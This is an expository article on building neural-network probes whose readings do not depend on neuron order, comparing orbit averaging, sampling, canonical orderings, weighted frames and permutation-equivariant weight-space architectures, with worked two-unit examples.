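# Neural network probes that do not depend on neuron order: orbit averaging and equivariant architectures

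## What a probe measures and why the order of neurons matters

A neural network computes a function by passing numbers through a sequence of layers. In the simplest kind, the multilayer perceptron, each layer consists of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function, called the activation function, to the total. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Training adjusts the weights and biases, which are called the network's parameters, until the outputs are good enough for the task.

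A probe is a function, usually a trained one, that takes some part of a network and returns a measurement. For example, it might predict how accurate an image classifier will be on new pictures, or indicate whether a chatbot's next answer is likely to be false. The network being measured is called the target network.

The neurons in a hidden layer have no natural order. Shuffling them, with each neuron keeping its own weights, changes the list of parameters but not the function the network computes. A probe that takes this list as input may still return a different number after the shuffle. The two main remedies are to average the probe's output over all orderings and to design the probe's architecture so that the order doesn't affect its output. Two alternative approaches instead use the target network's responses to inputs.

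### What a probe can read

Some probes read the weights and never run the target network. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*, list three uses that do not need the original training data: predicting a model's performance, finding a suitable model in a public repository, and editing a model without retraining it. For example, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals*, predicted the test accuracy of small image classifiers from their raw weights, using a public collection of thousands of such networks. They also classified implicit neural representations, which are small networks that each store a single image or 3D shape, so classifying the weights means classifying the stored content.

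Other probes read activations, the numbers that hidden neurons output while the network processes a particular input. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) describes the usual form as a lightweight classifier or regressor trained on the activations of a frozen network to predict a chosen property. These are the probes that matter most for large language models today. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) cites work that uses them to predict answer quality, detect hallucinations and monitor safety-relevant behaviour, and notes that developers already run them in deployed products to guard against misuse.

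The remaining option is to read outputs. *Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) describes a network f by its values f(p₁), …, f(p_N) on a fixed set of inputs and trains a second model to predict the network's properties from those values. The paper calls these inputs "probes", but "test inputs" is a safer name because it distinguishes them from the model doing the measuring. The method suits networks whose weights are secret because it only requires querying the network. The paper also studies a version that records the values in every hidden layer as well as the final output, so that version partly reads activations.

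Reordering the neurons leaves the outputs unchanged but moves the weights and activations to new positions.

### The permutation group and its action

Take a multilayer perceptron with n layers of weights, and let dᵢ be the number of neurons in layer i, so that d₀ counts the inputs and dₙ the outputs. Layer i has a weight matrix Wᵢ, with a row for each of its own neurons and a column for each neuron in the layer below, and a list of biases bᵢ. Writing σ for the activation function, the network computes

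f(x) = Wₙ σ( … σ(W₁x + b₁) … ) + bₙ.

A neuron permutation chooses an ordering for each hidden layer, and the choice in one layer places no restriction on the choice in another. The set of all neuron permutations is therefore a product, which Dayan, Eitan and Maron (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks*, write in the form

G = S(d₁) × S(d₂) × … × S(dₙ₋₁).

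Here S(m) is the symmetric group on m things, which consists of all m! ways of reordering them. It is a group because doing one reordering after another gives a reordering, and every reordering can be undone by another. The product leaves out the input and output layers because their neurons have fixed meanings, such as a particular pixel or label. G grows quickly as neurons are added. A single hidden layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 orderings, and two such layers have about 13 trillion.

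To see what a permutation does to the parameters, represent the reordering of layer i by a permutation matrix Pᵢ, which has a single 1 in every row and every column and zeros elsewhere. Then

Wᵢ becomes Pᵢᵀ Wᵢ Pᵢ₋₁, and bᵢ becomes Pᵢᵀ bᵢ,

with P₀ and Pₙ equal to the identity matrix, since inputs and outputs stay put. In words, a reordering of layer i shuffles the rows of Wᵢ, which hold the weights coming into that layer, and shuffles the columns of the next matrix Wᵢ₊₁ to match. For a network with one hidden layer, the proof that the function survives takes a line:

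W₂P σ(PᵀW₁x + Pᵀb₁) + b₂ = W₂PPᵀ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂.

The first step works because σ acts on every coordinate in the same way, so shuffling before or after applying σ gives the same result. The second works because PPᵀ is the identity. In a deeper network, the same cancellation happens at every hidden layer.

The idea also applies beyond perceptrons. For convolutional networks, the standard design for images, Zhou and colleagues apply the same rule to channels instead of neurons. Transformers, the design behind current language models, contain parallel components called attention heads, and *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) shows that these heads can be reordered too.

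The orbit of a parameter setting is the set of all settings that neuron permutations can produce from it. A probe Ψ is invariant if it returns the same value for all settings in the same orbit, that is, if Ψ(g·v) = Ψ(v) for every setting v and every permutation g. A map whose output is also arranged by neuron or by weight can instead be equivariant, which means that permuting the input permutes the output in the same way: Ψ(g·v) = g·Ψ(v).

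### A network with two hidden units

A very small network is enough to show the trouble. It has one input, one output and two hidden units with the ReLU activation function, which returns its argument when that is positive and zero otherwise:

f(x) = a₁ ReLU(w₁x + b₁) + a₂ ReLU(w₂x + b₂).

Let (w₁, b₁, a₁) = (1, 0, 2) and (w₂, b₂, a₂) = (3, 1, −1). The network then computes f(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − ReLU(3x + 1), so f(0) = −1 and f(1) = −2.

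Swapping the units puts (3, 1, −1) first and (1, 0, 2) second. The sum has the same two terms in the other order, so f is the same function. These two settings make up the whole orbit. The swap has to move all three numbers of each unit together. If we exchange the w's and b's but leave the a's in place, the network computes 2 ReLU(3x + 1) − ReLU(x), which equals 7 at x = 1 instead of −2.

The probe w₁ − w₂ equals −2 on the original network and 2 on the swapped one, even though both networks behave identically.

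The obvious way to train a probe on weights is to write all the parameters in one long list and feed the list to an ordinary network. Such a probe has a separate coefficient for each position in the list. The artificial probe w₁ − w₂ is the special case where those coefficients are 1, −1 and zeros. Nothing in this design forces the probe to give the same reading for two orderings of the same neurons, though it might learn to do so approximately if the training data includes enough orderings.

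Activation probes have the same weakness. At x = 1 the two hidden units output 1 and 4, or 4 and 1 after the swap, so a linear probe with coefficients (1, −1) gives −3 on one network and 3 on the other. Swapping the coefficients too restores the −3, but that requires knowing that the units were swapped, and this information isn't available for independently trained networks. Bakker and Louizos moved ordinary activation probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, two language models whose internal activations have the same width and depth, and the probes did no better than chance. This is good evidence that matching dimensions do not guarantee matching coordinates. It does not isolate the effect of neuron order, because the two models were trained separately and differ in many other ways.

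An equivariant map on the two-unit network might score each unit by the size of aₖwₖ, as a rough guide to which one to delete. The scores are (2, 3) before the swap and (3, 2) after it. Each score moves with its unit, as equivariance requires, but the sum is 5 both times. Adding up the per-unit outputs of an equivariant map in this way can therefore produce an invariant probe.

### One setting, one orbit, one function

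We can set three levels of strictness for how much a reading may depend on the way a network stores its function, and a reading that meets one level also meets the looser ones. At the loosest level, the reading may depend on the exact parameter setting, as w₁ − w₂ does. At the next, it must be constant on the orbit. At the strictest, it must be constant on the functional class, the set of all parameter settings that compute the same function. Zhao and colleagues call this set the fiber of the function, under the map that takes each parameter setting to the function it computes.

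The functional class always contains the orbit, and often other parameter settings too. With ReLU, for instance, doubling w₁ and b₁ and halving a₁ leaves f unchanged. In the two-unit network, this turns (1, 0, 2) into (2, 0, 1). The table shows how both changes affect one reading of each type.

| Reading | Original network | Units swapped | First unit rescaled | Constant on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
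| w₁ − w₂ | −2 | 2 | −1 | neither set |
| w₁ + w₂ | 4 | 4 | 5 | the orbit |
| f(1) | −2 | −2 | −2 | the functional class |

A quantity like f(1), which takes one value on each functional class, is a functional invariant. A probe can compute some functional invariants from the parameters alone. For example, the slope of f for large positive x is the sum of aₖwₖ over the units with positive wₖ, here 2 − 3 = −1, and neither the swap nor the rescaling changes it.

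The two sets are easy to confuse. Han and colleagues define a quotient space as the set of classes of weights that express the same function, and in the next sentence as the set of orbits of a symmetry group. These definitions agree only if the group can turn any setting of the weights into every other setting that expresses the same function, and the table shows that permutations alone cannot do this.

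Dayan and colleagues distinguish properties that depend only on the function a network computes from those that also depend on its weights but not on the order of its neurons, and their examples show that measuring either can be useful. A classifier's accuracy depends only on the function. The overall size of the weights and the curvature of the training loss around the current parameters are the same for every ordering, but can differ between two networks that behave identically. Someone studying how training went may well want to know the curvature, which a probe that depends only on the function could not measure. The strictest requirement, that a probe give the same result for any two networks that compute the same function, seems necessary only for probes meant to measure behaviour.

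### Two meanings of "universal"

Papers in this area use "universal" in two different senses. In one sense, it means that a method works on many target networks. Han and colleagues describe a 2024 method, Universal Neural Functionals, whose name refers to this sense because it extends permutation-equivariant processing to a wide range of architectures, including transformers.

In approximation theory, "universal" describes a family of probes, not a single probe, and means that the family can approximate any suitable measurement as closely as desired. Dayan and colleagues fix one target architecture and a compact (closed and bounded) set K of parameter settings. A family approximates a measurement Ψ on K if, for every tolerance ε > 0, it contains a probe Φ that differs from Ψ by less than ε at every setting in K. The family is universal for functional invariants, for example, if it approximates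 every continuous functional invariant on K.

Neither property implies the other. A program that reports a network's accuracy on a thousand fixed photographs will run on any classifier with the right labels, but it measures only that accuracy. Conversely, a family of probes might approximate every sensible measurement of two-unit networks but be unable to accept the parameters of a third unit. An approximation theorem also establishes only that the family contains a good probe, not whether training on a realistic number of example networks will find it.

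### The open problem

Invariance alone is easy to achieve, since a probe that returns 7 for every network is constant on every functional class. People want a general method for building probes that depend only on the function the target network computes, work across many target networks, can approximate any measurement of behaviour, and do not need too much compute to run.

Several papers pose parts of this problem. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, come closest to stating the underlying requirement. They argue that if a change to the parameters preserves the model's function but alters a quantity computed from its internals, that quantity belongs to the parameterization and not to the model. Lee and Kondor reach a similar conclusion through a thought experiment. If two language models give identical outputs on all inputs, anything one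 can learn from the behaviour of the first can also be learned from the behaviour of the second, so an ideal probe for the first should have a counterpart for the second. This requirement is weaker in one respect, because the counterpart may be a different probe with different coefficients, as in the repair above. Han and colleagues write that the goal of building models that handle many architectures at once while respecting permutation symmetry "remains largely unsolved".

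There are four approaches. Orbit averaging, which works with any probe, applies the probe to every ordering of the target network's neurons and reports the mean. Zhou and colleagues build the symmetry into the probe itself. Their probe is a weight-space network (a network whose input is another network's parameters) whose coefficients follow a sharing pattern that makes each layer equivariant, and a final pooling step makes the reading invariant. Sarangi and colleagues characterize the target network by its responses to a finite set of test inputs instead of by its parameters. Researchers who use activation probes look for readings that carry over from one model to another. Lee and Kondor restrict the probe to families that are preserved under a change of coordinates, while Bakker and Louizos replace the coordinates with each example's angular distances to a shared set of reference examples.

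## The case for averaging over neuron orderings

As a formula, the orbit average of a probe Ψ is

Ψ̄(v) = (1/|G|) Σ Ψ(g·v), where the sum runs over every g in G.

Here v is the target network's parameter setting, G is the group of neuron permutations, and |G| is its size. Mathematicians call the operation that turns Ψ into Ψ̄ the Reynolds operator. Its main advantage is that Ψ can be an ordinary neural network, trained by ordinary methods. Equivariant architectures, by contrast, need a custom design for each kind of symmetry, as Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024) point out in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*.

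### What averaging guarantees

The averaged probe Ψ̄ is invariant to neuron order. Its output on a reordered network h·v is the mean of Ψ(gh·v) over all g in G. As g runs through G, the product gh equals each element of G exactly once, because h has an inverse. The mean therefore has the same terms in a different order, so Ψ̄(h·v) = Ψ̄(v).

Averaging also leaves an invariant probe unchanged. If Ψ takes a single value on the orbit of v, every term in the sum equals that value, and so does the mean.

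Finally, averaging preserves accuracy. Suppose T is an invariant measurement and Ψ is within ε of T on every ordering of v. Then

|Ψ̄(v) − T(v)| = |(1/|G|) Σ (Ψ(g·v) − T(g·v))| ≤ ε.

The equality holds because T(v) = T(g·v) for every g, and the inequality holds because the mean of errors that are each at most ε is also at most ε. The condition "on every ordering" matters because averaging can worsen a probe that is accurate on a network as trained but very inaccurate on shuffled copies of it.

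Averaging therefore does not limit which invariant quantities a probe can measure. The argument above requires a probe that is accurate on a compact set K of parameter settings and on all reorderings of K. These are finitely many compact sets, so their union is also compact. A family of probes that can approximate any continuous function on any compact set contains one that is accurate on the whole union, and averaging that probe over the orderings keeps it just as accurate. Dym and colleagues prove a general version of this result that also covers equivariant maps, where each term's output is put back into the original order before the mean is taken.

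### What survives the average

Averaging over neuron orderings can make a probe useless. For example, in a two-unit network with units (w, b, a) = (1, 0, 2) and (3, 1, −1), the probe w₁ − w₂ is −2 in one order and 2 in the other, so its average is 0. The average is 0 for every two-unit network, so it carries no information about the network.

The probe w₁a₁ does better because its average varies from one network to another. Its value is 1 × 2 = 2 before the swap and 3 × (−1) = −3 after it, so the average is −0.5, half the sum of wₖaₖ over the two units.

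The difference is that w₁ − w₂ is linear in the parameters and w₁a₁ is not. A linear probe multiplies each parameter by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. Averaging over orderings moves each parameter through every position it can reach equally often, so those positions all get the same coefficient, the mean of the original ones. The averaged probe therefore depends only on sums over interchangeable parameters. For a network with one hidden layer, these are the sum of the weights leaving each input, the sum of the hidden biases, and the sum of the weights arriving at each output. The output biases stay separate because the outputs are not reordered. Between two hidden layers, any weight can move to any position, so the matrix contributes only the sum of its entries.

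This is a severe loss. A digit classifier with 784 inputs, 512 hidden neurons and 10 outputs has 407,050 parameters, but an averaged linear probe depends on only 805 totals. The totals also don't show which weights belong to the same neuron. In the two-unit network, swapping the units' w's and b's while leaving the a's in place keeps every total the same but changes the output at x = 1 from −2 to 7. No averaged linear probe can tell these two networks apart, but the averaged product w₁a₁ can, because it rises from −0.5 to 2.5.

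Averaging is no more useful for linear probes on activations. Averaging such a probe over the orderings of a hidden layer's neurons leaves a multiple of the layer's summed activations, whatever the original coefficients were. For averaging to be useful, the probe must therefore be nonlinear and able to respond to combinations of weights within a neuron.

### The number of orderings

Kicki, Ozay and Skrzypczyński (2020) note in *A Computationally Efficient Neural Network Invariant to the Action of Symmetry Subgroups* that the computation needed for the averaging formula grows in proportion to the size of the group, because the formula evaluates the probe once per ordering. A target network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons has (32!)² orderings, or about 7 × 10⁷⁰. At a billion evaluations a second, averaging over all of them would take some 10⁵⁴ years, so every practical version of orbit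 averaging uses a shortcut, and each shortcut has a drawback.

The simplest shortcut is to draw N orderings at random and average over those. The result is unbiased, meaning that its expected value is the full average, and its typical error is s/√N, where s is the standard deviation of the probe's readings across the orbit. For w₁a₁ on the two-unit network, the readings 2 and −3 each lie 2.5 from their mean, so s = 2.5. With 25 draws the typical error is 0.5, as large as the answer itself. Getting it down to 0.025 takes 10,000 draws. (With two orderings nobody would sample, of course, but the arithmetic is the same for 10⁷⁰.)

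Sampling is feasible because the size of the group does not appear in s/√N, but the sampled average is not exactly invariant. Two orderings of the same network have the same expected reading, but their actual readings differ by chance, and so do repeated readings of one network if each uses fresh draws.

Tahmasebi and Weber (2025), in *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry*, formalize the trade-off for a fixed list of permutations, with fixed weights, that must work for every probe in a family. If the family is rich enough, exact invariance requires all |G| permutations. The richness condition is needed because linear probes need far fewer. For the network with two layers of 32 neurons, shifting each layer cyclically gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 orderings, and averaging over these reproduces the full average of any linear probe.

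Approximate invariance requires far fewer permutations. Tahmasebi and Weber measure how much a probe's readings disagree between orderings, as a mean square, and show that about (8/3) ln|G| / ε permutations are enough to shrink this disagreement to a fraction ε of its original size. For two layers of 32 neurons, ln|G| is about 163, so roughly 43,500 permutations reduce the mean square to 1% of its original value and the typical disagreement to a tenth. For one particular probe, 100 random permutations achieve the same reduction on average. The larger number comes from requiring a single list of permutations to work for every probe in the family.

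Both figures are relative reductions. If a probe's readings vary a thousand times more between orderings of one network than its average reading varies between networks, cutting the variation between orderings to a tenth still leaves it a hundred times larger than the useful signal.

### Training on permuted copies

Another option is to shuffle the neurons of the example networks at random during training, with the labels unchanged, and then apply the probe once to each new target network. This is a form of data augmentation. For the squared error against a label y, a standard identity shows what it does:

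mean over g of (Ψ(g·v) − y)² = (Ψ̄(v) − y)² + mean over g of (Ψ(g·v) − Ψ̄(v))².

The first term on the right is the error of the averaged probe, and the second is the variance of the readings across the orbit. Training on permuted copies therefore penalizes dependence on neuron order as well as inaccuracy. If the correct label for the two-unit network were −0.5, the average of w₁a₁ would match it, but the training loss would still be 6.25, all from the variance.

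A probe that drives the second term to zero on every network is invariant. Training reduces the term only on the networks and orderings it samples, with no guarantee for others. Gandikota, Geiping and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Strategy to Provable Invariance via Orbit Mapping*, measured this gap for image rotations. They tested classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, rotating each test image in one-degree steps. Worst-case accuracy counted an image as correct only if the classifier labeled it correctly at every angle. Training on rotated copies raised worst-case accuracy from 1.3% to 44.7%, while average accuracy over rotations reached 76.0%, so the label given to many images still depended on the angle. Rotations are also far easier to cover than neuron orderings, because a full turn in one-degree steps has only 360 positions.

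### Choosing one ordering

A probe can avoid averaging by always using the same member of the orbit, chosen by a rule called a canonical ordering. One such rule sorts the neurons in each hidden layer from lowest to highest bias. Every ordering of a network gives the same result after sorting, so any probe applied to the sorted network is exactly invariant and needs only one evaluation. The rule works as long as no two neurons in a layer have the same bias, a condition known as general position.

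Gandikota and colleagues apply the same idea to images by rotating each one to a standard orientation before classification. Combined with training on images in this orientation, this step raised the plain classifier's worst-case accuracy to 68.6%, well above what augmentation achieved. Their invariance is not quite exact because rotating pixels requires interpolation, which sorting neurons does not.

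Sorting does not match neurons that play similar roles in different networks. In *Understanding and collapsing symmetries in neural network parameter spaces*, a Harvard bachelor's thesis, Sorensen (2020) trained 1,000 copies of the digit classifier described above and sorted their hidden neurons by a rule based on the weights. The average distance between two networks' first weight matrices fell from 82.9 to 82.7, and between their second from 16.3 to 15.2. Matching neurons by role would probably have reduced these distances more, though the experiment does not show how much the best possible ordering would have reduced them. A probe that reads sorted weights must still handle networks in which the tenth neuron plays different roles.

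Alignment methods fix a reference network r and reorder the target network to resemble it as closely as possible, usually by choosing the permutation g that minimizes ‖r − g·v‖², the sum of squared differences between corresponding parameters. With one hidden layer, this sum splits into a separate term for each pair of matched neurons, and standard algorithms find the best matching quickly. With more hidden layers, the best order for one layer depends on the order of the next, and the problem is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. In *Equivariant Deep Weight Space Alignment*, Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2024) also note that the best permutation may not be unique.

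Git Re-Basin, a widely used set of methods that Ainsworth and colleagues published in 2022, finds approximate matchings between the neurons of two networks. One of its three algorithms compares the weights directly. Another, activation matching, runs both networks on the same inputs and pairs neurons that respond similarly, one layer at a time. The third searches for a good permutation using a form of gradient descent.

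Navon and colleagues' method, Deep-Align, instead trains a neural network to predict the permutation. It encodes both networks, scores every possible pair of neurons in each layer, and converts the scores into a matching. Training examples are easy to produce by shuffling a network's neurons and adding some noise, with the shuffle as the target. If one network is an exact reordering of the other, Deep-Align provably recovers the correct alignment.

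Alignment quality varies. A common test is to move in a straight line from one network's parameters to the other's and record how far the loss rises along the line. If the networks are well matched, the rise should be small. In experiments by Navon and colleagues, aligning networks by matching their weights reduced the rise from 1.12 to 0.66 for a small image classifier, but increased it from 1.27 to 1.56 for VGG11, a deeper one.

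For a probe, aligning neurons to a reference r amounts to putting them in a canonical order, the one closest to r. If the algorithm always finds a unique best match, the probe's reading is exactly invariant to the neurons' original order. An approximate search may find different matches for different original orders, in which case the reading is no longer exactly invariant. The reading also depends on the choice of r.

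### Why canonical orderings make a probe jump

If we sort the two-unit network's units by bias before applying the probe w₁ − w₂, the unit (1, 0, 2) comes first because it has the lower bias, and the reading is −2 whichever way the network was stored. If we then gradually lower the other unit's bias from 1, the reading is still −2 at 0.01, but at −0.01 the units swap places and the reading becomes 2. The reading jumps by 4 between these two settings, although the network's output changes by at most 0.02 for any input x.

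A different sorting rule would only move the jump elsewhere. Each hidden unit corresponds to a point whose coordinates are its parameters, here (w, b, a). In two or more dimensions, unlike on a line, two points can move continuously into each other's places without meeting. Suppose two units swap places this way. They never coincide, so the rule always puts a definite one first. If the rule is continuous, the unit that starts first must stay first, because switching the order partway would make the sorted parameters jump. But the final network is a reordering of the original, so an invariant rule must put the same parameters first as before, and these now belong to the other unit. A sorting rule therefore cannot be both continuous and invariant.

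Dym and colleagues prove this for any collection of two or more points in two or more dimensions, which includes every network with one hidden layer of at least two neurons. The same walk works for two neurons in any hidden layer of a deeper network. Sorting is continuous only when each item is a single number. Jegelka and Tahmasebi (2025), in *Recent developments in geometric machine learning*, illustrate this with the list 5, 3, 3. Changing one 3 to 3.01 barely alters the sorted list, but if each number has a second number attached, the same change can make the attached numbers swap places.

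Despite this result, a probe that uses a canonical ordering can still give continuous readings. If the original probe is continuous and invariant, its reading is the same on both sides of a crossing, and training may make a probe nearly invariant. But a continuous probe no longer guarantees a continuous reading, so a small update to the target network can change the reading abruptly. *A Canonicalization Perspective on Invariant and Equivariant Learning* (2024) attributes the disappointing performance of some existing methods to this discontinuity.

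### Averaging over a few chosen orderings

A frame selects a small set of orderings based on the target network, and the probe averages over that set instead of using one ordering or all of them. Dym and colleagues credit the idea to Puny and colleagues. The average is exactly invariant if the selection rule gives the same set of reordered networks for every network in the orbit. For instance, a frame could contain all the orderings in which the biases within each layer never decrease. This frame contains one ordering if no two neurons in a layer share a bias, and k! orderings if k neurons in one layer share a bias. If all the hidden biases are zero, it contains the entire group.

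Frames handle ties properly, but they do not remove the jumps. For the same collections of points, Dym and colleagues prove that only the frame containing all n! orderings is guaranteed to preserve continuity. An average that gives equal weight to a smaller set of orderings must add or drop whole orderings at some points, and the reading jumps there.

Their remedy is to let the weights vary. They sort the neurons in several ways, apply the probe to each sorted version, and weight each result by the smallest gap between any two neurons in that sort. As two neurons get close to swapping places in a sort, this gap shrinks to zero, so the ordering has no weight when it changes.

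In the two-unit example, combine a sort by bias with a sort by w. When the second bias is 0.01, both sorts put (1, 0, 2) first and the weighted reading is −2. At −0.01, the sort by bias gives 2, but its gap is only 0.01 against a gap of 2 for the sort by w, so the weighted reading is about −1.98. The jump of 4 has become a change of 0.02. (A third sort would cover networks whose units tie on both b and w.)

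For n distinct points in d dimensions, (n − 1)d sorts are enough. A network with one input, one output and a single hidden layer of 32 neurons therefore needs 93 orderings instead of 32! (about 2.6 × 10³⁵). If some neurons may be identical, the known constructions use many more orderings, and in practice the probe would sample from them by sorting along random directions. Deeper networks are harder because a neuron's incoming weights come from neurons that can themselves be reordered, so a fixed combination of those weights no longer gives the same score under every ordering.

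Dym and colleagues compared these options on handwritten digits. They turned each image into 100 points in the plane, listed in random order, and trained a small multilayer perceptron to classify the digit. The sampling methods used one random ordering per training step and 1, 5, 10 or 25 per test example.

| Method | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No invariance | 25.5 |
| Sorting by horizontal position | 85.6 |
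| Weighted frame, fixed directions | 75.5 / 85.6 / 87.1 / 88.4 |
| Weighted frame, random directions | 74.2 / 85.9 / 87.6 / 88.7 |
| Random sampling from all orderings | 21.0 / 22.4 / 22.6 / 22.6 |

Weighted frames beat plain sorting by about 3 points with 25 samples, matched it with 5, and trailed it by around 10 with one. Continuity seems to help, but much less than having any sensible order at all. The result for random sampling is the most worrying for orbit averaging. Going from 1 to 25 test samples added only 1.6 points, so noise in the final average was not the main problem. More likely, the perceptron learned little from orderings that changed at every step, which would also be a concern for training on permuted copies. The inputs were points in the plane, not network weights, so the figures may not transfer. However, a hidden layer of 100 neurons has as many orderings as a set of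 100 points, about 10¹⁵⁸.

A more flexible shortcut is to learn which orderings to sample. A small auxiliary network takes the target network's parameters and random noise, and assigns each neuron a score. The neurons are sorted by score, the main probe is applied to the reordered network, and the process repeats with new noise. If reordering the target network's neurons reorders the distribution of scores in the same way, the probe's expected output is exactly invariant. The proof relabels terms as it did for the full average. Any finite number of draws still leaves some sampling error. Frames are the special case in which the distribution over orderings is uniform over a few of them, and canonical orderings are the case in which it is concentrated on one. Unlike uniform sampling, this method allows training to shift probability towards orderings that the main probe handles well.

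The auxiliary network must itself be permutation-equivariant, because reordering the neurons must reorder its scores in the same way. Deep-Align meets the same requirement with an encoder built from equivariant layers. The learned shortcuts therefore reduce how much equivariant design a probe needs, but do not eliminate it.

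## The case for architectures that build the symmetry in

A probe can be built from operations that respect the symmetry under neuron reordering, instead of being made invariant afterwards by averaging. One evaluation then gives an exactly invariant reading, with no sampling error. If every operation is continuous, the reading is too, so it avoids the jumps that canonical orderings cause. The drawback is that the designer has to work out which operations the target network's symmetries allow.

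### A network as a set of neurons

With one hidden layer, this is easy. If the target network has one input and one output, neuron k has three parameters (wₖ, bₖ, aₖ), and the network is just a set of such triples plus an output bias. A probe can apply one function φ to every triple, add up the results, and apply a second function ρ to the sum:

Ψ(v) = ρ( Σ φ(wₖ, bₖ, aₖ) ).

Reordering the neurons only reorders the terms of the sum, so Ψ is invariant. In this design, called DeepSets, φ and ρ can both be ordinary neural networks, trained together, and the computation grows with the number of neurons instead of the number of orderings.

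φ must be applied before adding, because plain totals lose track of which weights belong to the same neuron. With φ(w, b, a) = a ReLU(w + b) and no further processing, the two-unit network with neurons (1, 0, 2) and (3, 1, −1) gives 2 − 4 = −2, which is f(1), so the design can compute a functional invariant exactly. Dayan and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that the design is also universal for sets.

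### Why depth is harder

In a network with two hidden layers, a second-layer neuron has one incoming weight from each first-layer neuron, and the first-layer neurons have no fixed order either. If φ took these weights as a list, its output would change whenever we reordered the first layer.

A probe that treats the rows and columns of each matrix as unordered, independently of the other matrices, discards too much information. Reordering the first hidden layer applies the same permutation to the rows of W₁ and the columns of W₂. Shuffling the rows of W₁ alone usually changes the network's function, but such a probe would still give the same reading. The probe needs to ignore neuron order while preserving which row of one matrix belongs with which column of the next.

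### Deriving an equivariant layer

*Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, 2023) gave the first full description of the linear layers that build in this symmetry. Its probes, called Deep Weight Space networks, alternate these layers with nonlinear functions applied to each number separately. The Neural Functional Networks of Zhou and colleagues use a mathematically equivalent layer.

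Such a layer takes one number for each weight and bias of the target network and returns a new number for each. A general linear layer has a coefficient θ(p, q) for every output position p and input position q. Equivariance requires

θ(g·p, g·q) = θ(p, q) for every neuron permutation g.

If a permutation maps one pair of positions to another, the two pairs must share a coefficient. To find the layer, we only need to sort the pairs into classes.

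Reordering the m neurons in a hidden layer cannot change whether two bias positions refer to the same neuron or to different ones, so two coefficients remain instead of m². The new value for neuron j is αbⱼ + β Σ b, a multiple of its old value plus a multiple of the sum of the layer's biases.

Entry (j, k) of the weight matrix Wᵢ connects neuron k of layer i − 1 to neuron j of layer i. Any entry of the same matrix may share its row, its column, both or neither. These four cases give four coefficients, which we can attach to the entry itself, its row sum, its column sum and the matrix total. Other matrices and biases contribute fewer terms, as the table shows for a matrix well away from the input and output layers.

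| Source | Terms in the new value at position (j, k) of Wᵢ | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Wᵢ | the entry, the sum of row j, the sum of column k, the total | 4 |
| Wᵢ₊₁ | the sum of column j, the total | 2 |
| Wᵢ₋₁ | the sum of row k, the total | 2 |
| bᵢ | bias j, the total | 2 |
| bᵢ₋₁ | bias k, the total | 2 |
| Each other hidden matrix or bias list | the total | 1 |

The rows for Wᵢ₊₁ and Wᵢ₋₁ account for the coupling between matrices. Row j of Wᵢ holds a neuron's incoming weights, and column j of Wᵢ₊₁ holds the same neuron's outgoing weights.

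For example, a layer that adds each row's sum to its entries turns a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) into one with rows (4, 5) and (10, 11). If we swap the columns first, the layer returns rows (5, 4) and (11, 10), which is the same result with its columns swapped.

Building the symmetry into a linear layer greatly reduces its number of coefficients. For example, a target network with two inputs, two hidden layers of 32 neurons and one output has 1,185 parameters. A general linear layer on these parameters has 1,404,225 coefficients, while an equivariant one has 75, regardless of how wide the hidden layers are.

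The number of coefficients grows with the square of the number of inputs and outputs, because these have fixed meanings and need separate coefficients. Zhou and colleagues therefore built a smaller layer that treats inputs and outputs as if they could be reordered like hidden neurons. To keep them distinguishable, they add a position code to the weights of each input and output. In their experiments, this version performed as well as the full layer or better with a fraction of the coefficients.

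Equivariant architectures in effect apply orbit averaging to each linear layer, with nonlinear functions in between. Suppose we apply any linear layer to every reordering of the network, put each output back in the original order and take the mean. Averaging gives all pairs in a class the same coefficient, so the result is always a layer of the form above. This gives a simple formula for averaging a linear layer, but there is no such formula for averaging a whole nonlinear probe.

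### From layers to a reading

To make its output invariant, the probe finishes by summing over every index that can be reordered and passing the sums through an ordinary network. Without layers before the summing step, that network would receive only totals of the probe's inputs, as an averaged linear probe does.

The earlier layers combine the weights of the same unit. Each position can hold several numbers, called channels. In the two-unit network, one equivariant layer can copy aₖ into a second channel next to wₖ, and a small network applied at every position can approximate their product. Summing the products gives 2 − 3 = −1, which is twice the orbit average of w₁a₁.

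With more layers, the probe can run the target network on a chosen input x. It places x next to the first-layer weights, multiplies each weight by its input, sums along the rows, adds the biases and applies the activation function. It then copies the activations to the columns of the next matrix and repeats. Navon and colleagues prove that Deep Weight Space networks can approximate this calculation for ReLU networks as closely as desired if the weights and inputs are bounded.

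They also report that the layers work with only one target architecture, that the code is somewhat complicated, and that the probes were hard to train on some tasks, presumably because good starting weights were hard to find.

### Treating the network as a graph

The derivation above covers plain multilayer perceptrons, and each new kind of layer needs its own derivation. *Graph Metanetworks for Processing Diverse Neural Architectures* (Lim, Maron and colleagues, 2023) avoids these derivations by turning the target network into a graph. Each neuron becomes a node and each weight a number on an edge. Each layer also gets a bias node, connected to each neuron in the layer by an edge that holds the neuron's bias.

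The probe is then a graph neural network, which works by message passing. Every node starts with a list of numbers. In each round, a shared function computes a message from each neighbour, using the two nodes' numbers and the weight on the edge between them. Each node adds up its messages and updates its numbers with a second shared function, and the edges update in a similar way. After the last round, the probe sums over the edges to get its reading. Because the functions are the same everywhere and the messages are summed, relabelling the nodes only relabels the node and edge results, and the reading stays the same.

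On the two-unit network, one round of message passing in both directions gives hidden node k access to wₖ, bₖ and aₖ. Summing over nodes then reproduces the set construction.

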